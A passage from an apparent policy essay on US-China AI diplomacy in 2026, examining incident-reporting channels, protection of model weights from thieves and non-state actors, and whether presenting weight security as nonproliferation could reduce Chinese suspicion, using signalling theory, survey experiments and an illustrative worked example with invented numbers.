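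Eleven days later, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In the essay, Amodei called for a slowdown and recommended blocking chip sales to China, restricting distillation and preventing the theft of weights. The ministry's spokesman replied that spreading "threat narratives" and engaging in vicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Zhao, the technology analyst, reads this as an objection to how Amodei presented his case, not a position on slowing down. That is probably right, because the reporter had specifically mentioned Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. It is unknown whether Beijing objected to the recommendation on weights.

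Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on the weekend of 19 and 20 September. He told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026). He also said the two sides needed to discuss subjects such as uncontrollable AI agents and non-state actors, including cyber threats. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that the two men had discussed AI issues, but gave no details.

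The presidents' meeting in Washington that week produced the firmest agreement so far, because both governments put it in writing. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, quotes nearly identical texts from the White House and China's State Council. Both governments announced a dialogue to exchange views on "risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the State Council uses "AI". Neither passage mentions non-state actors.

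Neither passage defines an incident. The channel could help nonproliferation if it covered stolen weights, since an American company that lost a dangerous model to a criminal gang would want Chinese police to look for it too. But a government might hesitate to admit such a loss to its main rival, or suspect that the rival was the thief. Xiao had suggested in September that governments tell each other about serious accidents, cyberattacks, unexpected model behaviour and newly discovered vulnerabilities, but she did not mention stolen weights.

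According to Xinhua, Guo said on 28 September that China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the dialogue, and stressed the central role of the United Nations. That emphasis is in tension with Bessent's idea of rolling out American best practices to the world. On 8 October a reporter asked when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Guo's colleague Mao Ning told the reporter to ask the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site.

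### Shenzhen and after

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described his plans for the dialogue, which included exchanges on testing advanced models before release and keeping AI under human control, and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). He did not say whether the channel was working. VOA's summary does not mention non-state actors, though testing models before release could well include checking whether they would help terrorists. Three days after the speech, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for more dialogue on AI and opposed treating too many subjects as security matters, as VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026) reported from Vietnam.

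Days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, Washington signed the San Francisco Declaration and issued its rule on renting out advanced chips, which was roughly what Xiao had advised against. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, but the meeting went ahead on 19 November.

According to Xinhua's account, relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The article does not mention terrorists or criminals in connection with AI. Trump's position was less clear. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but Fox News reported him as saying that he and Xi both wanted regulations.

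The next day Bessent said on CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that a human should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this. Bessent again paired cooperation with the need for American laboratories to stay ahead, which he called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. His November remarks differed from those in May, when he had presented China as a partner against hackers.

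The public record by the end of November looks like this:

| Subject | What Washington reported | What Beijing reported | Where it stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official dialogue on AI | Agreed in May, established in September | The same | Agreed in writing |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September | The same | Agreed in writing, but neither side had said it was working |
| Protocol to keep models from non-state actors | Bessent said in May that the two sides would set one up | Nothing in its reported statements | One side's account, and no published text |
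| Human involvement in major military decisions | Bessent said in November that the presidents had agreed | A general call by Xi for human control of AI | One side's account, and not in writing |

The two sides may have held another round of the dialogue since then. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that they had confirmed one for 27 November, and it counted the September talks between Bessent and He as the first. Public reports do not make clear whether the November meeting took place or whether non-state actors were on the agenda.

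In Shenzhen, Xi did praise one kind of cooperation against non-state actors, saying that joint work against drug trafficking and telephone and online fraud had brought good results and could go further. Both governments can therefore acknowledge working together against criminals while they compete over technology. But the drug traffickers and fraudsters were not using anything that either government wanted to keep from the other.

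## Can the stated purpose change how Beijing reads the same security measure?

Beijing has heard that American weights must be guarded both to keep a national lead and to prevent proliferation, once from the same official in the same interview. In theory, the stated reason should matter, but talk of staying ahead probably raises Chinese suspicion more than talk of terrorists lowers it. Experiments on Chinese and American citizens suggest that changing the emphasis does little to reduce suspicion. Acts that a government seeking dominance would avoid should reduce it more.

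### Forts and burglars

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) compares the security of states with that of a household. A homeowner can bar the windows, and only criminals have reason to mind. States find it harder to protect themselves without threatening others, because many of the things that protect one state could also help it harm another. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also seize German trade and colonies, whatever the British intended.

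Jervis argued that when defensive weapons are useless for attack, peaceful states can recognise one another by the weapons they buy, and have some warning when a neighbour starts buying offensive ones. His most obvious example of a defensive weapon is a fort, which can't occupy territory. Encryption and isolated networks are like forts in this respect.

Defensive measures can still worry other countries. In 1936, according to Churchill, the German foreign minister said that the countries of Central Europe would change their foreign policies once fortifications kept France out of Germany. States also worry about the size of a rival's advantage. At the London naval conference of 1930, Japan wanted 70 per cent as many heavy cruisers as the United States, and the Americans would accept only 60. The Japanese spokesman said that the difference would make an American attack possible, and that the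 Americans seemed to want that possibility because they insisted on the lower figure. A Chinese official could likewise accept that American companies need to secure their model weights and still ask why the United States needs to be two years ahead.

The stated purpose can't change the security measure itself, but it might show Beijing what the protected model is for. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, distinguishes a "greedy" state from an insecure one. The usual advice is to deter a greedy state, but doing the same to an insecure one may only frighten it further. Beijing and Washington each have to decide which kind of state the other is.

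Telling Beijing that only thieves need mind better security for model weights doesn't help much. Senator Tom Connally made a similar argument at a Senate hearing on the NATO treaty in 1949, when he compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed. Jervis treats the exchange as a failure of empathy, because leaders who think their own peaceful intentions are obvious will take any complaint as proof of aggression. If China complained about better security for model weights, Americans would likewise be wrong to conclude that it was planning a theft.

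### Why threats are easier to believe

A government that wants to dominate China and one that only fears terrorists would both like China to stay calm, so both have a reason to say they are worried about terrorists. Such a statement does little to distinguish them. Talk of dominance may lead China to spend more and spy more, so a government that doesn't seek dominance has little reason to talk that way unless it is addressing another audience. Chinese officials can therefore reasonably give more weight to an alarming statement than to a reassuring one, even when the same person makes both.

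Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, describes two ways for leaders to make their statements more believable. They can "sink costs" by paying in advance for something, such as mobilising troops, or "tie hands" by making a public commitment that people at home will punish them for breaking. Either method reveals a government's purpose only if it burdens a lying government more than an honest one. A government seeking dominance would gladly pay for a billion-dollar programme to protect weights, so the spending would be almost no evidence of a government's purpose.

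Kai Quek, a political scientist who runs experiments on signalling, has added two more kinds of cost. Instalment costs fall due over time, as with a promise to pay for inspections every year. Reducible costs come at the start, but the sender can recover some of them later by doing what it said it would. An American investment in a joint centre for testing models might be an example, since the money would be wasted if Washington then refused to share results. According to Quek's summary of the experiments on the University of Hong Kong's *Professor Kai Quek* page, all four kinds could make a message more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs could when it was low.

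An act that seems like obvious proof in Washington might still mean much less in Beijing. In three earlier experiments, Quek found that participants he had assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs as a signal, but the participants who received these signals did not give way as the senders expected. These experiments were about whether a state would stand firm, though, and there is less research on how a state shows that it means no harm.

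A government can suffer for breaking a reassuring promise if the promise is specific enough that others can tell it was broken. Quek found that leaders lose support at home when they enter a conflict after promising not to fight. Takei, who ran a survey experiment in the United States about imagined military build-ups by China and Japan, adds that breaking a commitment to peace can damage a state's reputation abroad, though evidence on when this happens is limited. Beijing can learn more from a promise to apply one security standard to every developer than from a promise to "stop terrorists", because the first is much easier to check.

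### Speaking to two audiences

American officials who talk about AI and China often have American voters in mind. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said "America has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites both as evidence that the two parties agree. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives newer examples, including President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

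A Chinese official who knows that such talk is popular should discount it somewhat, and there is some reason to expect that he would. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a review of psychological research for the US Army War College, reports that East Asians tend to consider a wider range of causes for other people's behaviour, whereas Americans more readily attribute it to character. If Chinese officials are similar, they may attribute such talk to an election or a budget fight. But the research is mostly about ordinary people in everyday situations, and Abbe also reports that Chinese observers see the United States more negatively than Americans see China.

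Statements meant for a domestic audience can also cause trouble abroad. During the US-China trade war, Quek and John Koo tested "win frames", which present backing down as a victory. Some of these frames reduced the damage that de-escalating did to the Chinese government's standing with its public. But a US claim to have won too could undermine Beijing's effort, even if the United States had backed down. Similarly, Chinese leaders could find an agreement on keeping models from terrorists harder to defend at home if the US treasury secretary had just said, as Bessent did in May, that China was talking only because the United States was ahead.

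### The risks of race talk

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) separates the risks of talking about an AI race from the risks of having one. Such talk can do harm before anyone is racing, because developers who believe they must win may cut corners on safety and governments may come to see cooperation as foolish. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) also warns that the story of an "AI arms race" adds to the danger.

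Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a 2025 sequel, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes. He wrote that the story of a race between the United States and China for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects still was one. He argued that almost all the people promoting its strongest versions were in the West, and that many of them stood to gain investment or lighter regulation. In his view, the actual race to AGI was mainly between American companies.

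If he is right, talk of a race is partly commercial lobbying and is weaker evidence of Washington's aims than it seems. That should reassure Beijing a little, but only until the lobbying succeeds, because a chip control or a subsidy has the same effect on China whether officials wanted dominance or believed a company's sales pitch.

Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China still did not seem determined to race to superintelligence, and they urged the United States not to provoke it. Their advice is sensible if they have read China correctly, but it rests more on reasoning about how rivals behave than on any measured effect of American talk on Chinese policy. Such an effect would be hard to measure. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out that the Chinese government's deliberations are opaque, so scholars have to infer its intentions from public messages and successive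 changes in the rules.

### What surveys in China and the United States found

Researchers have run experiments on China's citizens, though they can't run them on its leaders. *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) reports parallel surveys of the Chinese and American publics, with experiments built in. People in each country answered questions about the other, so the researchers could look for the misunderstanding behind a security dilemma, in which each side regards its own actions as defensive and does not see how they look to the other. They also tested a remedy that scholars often recommend, having people consider the other side's point of view.

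They found evidence of the misunderstanding in both countries, and it was especially pronounced among the Chinese respondents. Taking the other side's perspective changed which policies people preferred, but often towards escalation rather than cooperation. It could backfire when people saw a threat to their country's identity or goals. A Chinese citizen who imagines himself as an American official afraid of losing the lead may conclude that the official will act on that fear and that China should prepare.

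The unreviewed first version of *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), however, reanalysed survey and experimental data from the two countries and reported that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation. It also reported that nationalism was consistently associated with more hawkish views. The peer-reviewed study deserves more weight, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat the backfire as a general rule.

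Bell and Quek (2025) came closer to the question of wording in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, which surveyed people in both countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted some respondents to think about factors that are supposed to ease a security dilemma, including the difference between offensive and defensive measures, economic ties and nuclear weapons. None of these prompts easily reduced people's sense of threat.

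That result is evidence against the idea that Washington could calm China by describing weight security as defensive. It is not decisive, because a general reminder that some measures are defensive differs from a specific reason for one measure, especially if the government then acts on that reason. The experiment also looked only for ways to lower suspicion. It did not test whether talk of keeping a national lead would raise it, and words could easily alarm people more than they calm them.

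It is uncertain how far these results apply to leaders. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments, each tried on both political elites and the public, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. In a separate experiment, he and his colleagues found that costly signals affected the judgements of both members of Israel's parliament and the public, although the politicians' responses varied a good deal with their general views on foreign policy. So a result from the Chinese public is a reasonable first guess at how Chinese officials would respond.

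But China's leaders receive secret intelligence and make important decisions in committees. Another experiment by Kertzer and colleagues found that groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and then changed their minds less when given new information. If the Politburo behaves like those groups, one American statement will sway it less than it would sway a typical survey respondent. Chinese citizens may also be careful about what they tell a survey on foreign policy.

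Beijing will not necessarily feel less threatened as China grows stronger. *The Damocles Delusion*, which draws on experiments in the United States and China and a survey of Russian elites, finds that a sense of national power makes people rely more on instinct and therefore see more threats. This might mean leaders of rising states feel more fear than leaders of declining ones.

Public opinion also matters because it affects how much room Chinese leaders have. In a 2015 survey experiment in China, Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston tested several ways for a leader to make concessions in a territorial crisis. Concessions were more popular when the leader accepted United Nations mediation or pointed to the harm conflict would do to China's development, and less popular when the leader backed down in the face of American military threats. An agreement on model weights would probably be easier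 to defend in China if it looked like a common effort against criminals rather than a concession to a stronger country.

A survey experiment could directly test whether the stated purpose matters. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) has surveyed Chinese and American elites from government, business, universities, the armed forces and the media, so such people can be surveyed. A researcher could give them all the same description of a security programme, vary only the stated reason for it, and compare their answers.

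### An invented example

A example with made-up numbers shows why a reassuring statement may achieve so little. Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that Washington seeks dominance. Out of 100 possible American governments, he would expect 70 to seek dominance and 30 not to. All 100 would secure their model weights, so he learns nothing from the security about which kind he faces, and his estimate stays at 70 per cent.

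Suppose that 40 per cent of the dominance-seekers would justify the lock by citing the American lead, and that only 10 per cent of the others would. That makes 28 dominance-seekers and 3 others. If the official hears that justification, the chance that he faces a dominance-seeker is 28 out of 31, or about 90 per cent.

The remaining governments talk about nonproliferation. They include 42 of the dominance-seekers (60 per cent) and 27 of the others (90 per cent). If the official hears this wording, his belief that the government seeks dominance falls to 42 out of 69, or 61 per cent. Talk of the lead raises his suspicion by 20 points, but talk of nonproliferation lowers it by only 9, because most dominance-seekers use that wording too.

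Suppose Washington did something that 10 per cent of dominance-seekers and 50 per cent of other governments would be willing to do. That gives 7 dominance-seekers and 15 others. Seeing the act alone would lower the official's estimate of the chance that Washington seeks dominance to 7 in 22, or 32 per cent.

In general, if the official starts with belief *p*, and a share *a* of dominance-seekers and a share *b* of others would do what he has just seen, his new belief is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). The result depends heavily on where he starts:

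| Starting belief that Washington seeks dominance | After lead wording | After nonproliferation wording | After the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63% | 22% | 8% |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 17% |
| 70% | 90% | 61% | 32% |
| 90% | 97% | 86% | 64% |
| 95% | 99% | 93% | 79% |

An official who is already 95 per cent sure hardly reacts to either wording, though the act still lowers his confidence to 79 per cent.

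An official's judgment also depends on the combination of words and acts. The following figures assume that a government's willingness to perform the act does not depend on its wording. An official who started at 70 per cent would end at 24 per cent if he heard nonproliferation wording and then saw the act, but at 65 per cent if he heard lead wording first. If he heard nonproliferation wording and had good reason to expect the act, but it never came, he would end at 74 per cent, more suspicious than when he started.

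The reassuring wording could also lose its effect. If dominance-seekers learned that it calmed China, more of them would use it. Once 90 per cent of both kinds of government used it, hearing it would leave the official's belief that a government seeks dominance at 70 per cent. Electoral politics would also weaken the alarming wording. If 30 per cent of the harmless governments talked about keeping the lead because voters liked it, that wording would raise his belief only to 76 per cent.

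All these figures are invented, and different ones could make the wording matter more or less. They illustrate that a statement or act, however sincere or expensive, helps an observer tell the two kinds of government apart only if one kind would choose it more often than the other.

### Acts that would support a nonproliferation claim

A useful act is therefore one that a government worried about terrorists could accept but a government seeking dominance would find painful. A modest example is publishing a list of the attackers that a security standard is meant to stop. Anyone can write such a list, but it becomes informative if the government also explains which models the standard covers and why each attacker is included. Outsiders could then check whether the models most useful to terrorists got the strongest protection. A government seeking dominance would be reluctant to leave its other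 valuable models less protected. The list can still include Chinese intelligence, but the government should explain that this is because a copy stolen by a state can leak.

Washington would give up more by applying one standard to all developers. It could set the same security and release rules for every model with a given dangerous ability, whether the developer was American or Chinese and whether or not it published its weights. American companies that fell short would lose business. A government seeking dominance might accept that, since it could still benefit from a stricter rule at home. It would be much less willing to let a Chinese laboratory that met the standard buy the same chips or serve the same customers as an American one. Beijing would therefore learn most from how Washington treated such a laboratory. It would also learn something about Washington's purpose if American assessors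 found a reason to fail every Chinese applicant.

Beijing would probably learn the most about Washington's purpose from reciprocal duties. Each government could agree to make its own developers guard dangerous weights, to prosecute thieves, and to warn the other if a dangerous model went missing. Martin (2010) notes in *International Institutions* that institutions can influence states by creating commitments and by serving as costly signals, and this arrangement could do both. Washington could go further and help Chinese laboratories with their security, since a government that feels less vulnerable has less reason to act rashly. Jervis mentions a precedent from the late 1950s and early 1960s, when some American analysts thought both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better.

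Better security at Chinese laboratories would also make it harder for the United States to spy on them or sabotage them. A government seeking dominance would hate to give up that ability. Governments without such aims might also hesitate, for ordinary intelligence reasons, so the example assumes that only half of them would take the step. Jervis suggests breaking a large exchange into a series of small ones, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. The two governments could begin by reporting thefts, then compare ways of testing models, and only later consider inspections. Inspections would give some warning of bad behaviour, but they could not guarantee that a government's aims would stay the same.

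American officials can also quickly discredit a claim that a measure is meant to prevent proliferation. Restricting people by nationality does this, as does penalising open models only when they are Chinese. Boasting does too, though it is the easiest of these mistakes to avoid. Using information from a joint programme to choose targets for sanctions would be worse, because it would make Beijing regret having cooperated.

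### Beijing may not be listening

A sceptic could say that Beijing discounts any purpose Washington states. The Chinese Commerce Ministry calls so many American restrictions pretexts that it would probably call this one a pretext too. China's strongest responses have also followed actions that hurt Chinese companies.

This is a good reason to expect little from a new slogan. But Chinese officials do not seem to ignore American words entirely, since Chinese state media quoted Bessent's remarks about winning. A leader who thinks the remarks are campaign talk still has to deal with citizens who take them literally and officials who can use them to ask for a larger budget. Even if Chinese officials did ignore American words, Washington would lose nothing in Beijing by dropping talk of a lead.

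Public accusations of bad faith are also poor evidence of what Chinese officials think in private. A ministry that expected to negotiate over an American measure might call it a pretext regardless of what it believed. Abbe recommends that governments seek out a rival's view instead of trying to imagine it. Here, that would mean asking Chinese officials which actions would change their minds. They might answer tactically, for example by demanding chips, but their answers would at least show whether they wanted anything a nonproliferation policy could reasonably give them.

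### Votes and money at home

Arguing that security helps the US beat China may also be the most effective way to get it funded. Isolated data centres are expensive, and Congress may be more willing to pay for them to counter a national rival than to stop terrorists who have not yet stolen any weights. Dropping the argument would be a mistake if it meant that companies never got the defences they need, since both terrorists and spies would benefit.

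The trade-off may not be necessary. Seven paired surveys by Kertzer and colleagues, covering 2004 to 2024, found that American foreign-policy elites thought the public was more isolationist than it really was. Politicians may therefore underestimate how far voters would support a measure that also protects other countries. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an early American survey experiment that tested several messages about an AI arms race. Most changed little, but one reduced agreement, by a reported 27 per cent, that the United States should invest more in military AI. Neither result shows that voters would pay for weight security to stop terrorists, but together they suggest that officials should test whether the trade-off is necessary before they assume it is.

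If talk of keeping a national lead in AI wins votes, a president who avoids it loses votes, and Beijing might take him more seriously for that reason. The effect would be limited, because a president seeking dominance might also give up a few votes to keep China calm. Putting the nonproliferation purpose into law would be a stronger signal. Congress could define the covered models by their dangerous abilities and apply the rules to every developer. A later president who wanted to use the rules only against China would then have to change the law in public.

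### Is the label honest?

The most serious worry about a nonproliferation label is that it may be false. Among the most skilled attackers, China is the most likely to steal model weights, and many people who want the strongest defences want them because of China. Calling those defences a measure against terrorists would then be deceptive, and Beijing would probably find out, because American officials explain their motives in hearings, interviews and leaked memos. Beijing would then have reason to doubt American reassurances on other subjects.

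A speaker who says the purpose is to prevent proliferation is being honest if he can name China as a likely thief and still mean it. He could say that he expects Chinese intelligence to try to steal the weights, that any stolen copy might reach criminals, and that he would not object to a careful Chinese laboratory building the same model itself. This statement names the threat from China, so a company could still use it to justify isolated networks and careful vetting. But it also commits the speaker to accepting Chinese progress that doesn't depend on theft, and many American officials would refuse to say that.

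Officials who want both to stop terrorists and to stay ahead of China can't truthfully claim only the first purpose. They could say which security measures serve which purpose, and what they would and would not do with a lead. That would alarm Beijing more than a pure nonproliferation argument would, though perhaps less than a vague promise to win. Officials should not describe the measures as nonproliferation at all if they would want the same ones without any terrorist threat and would object to a careful Chinese laboratory catching up by its own work.
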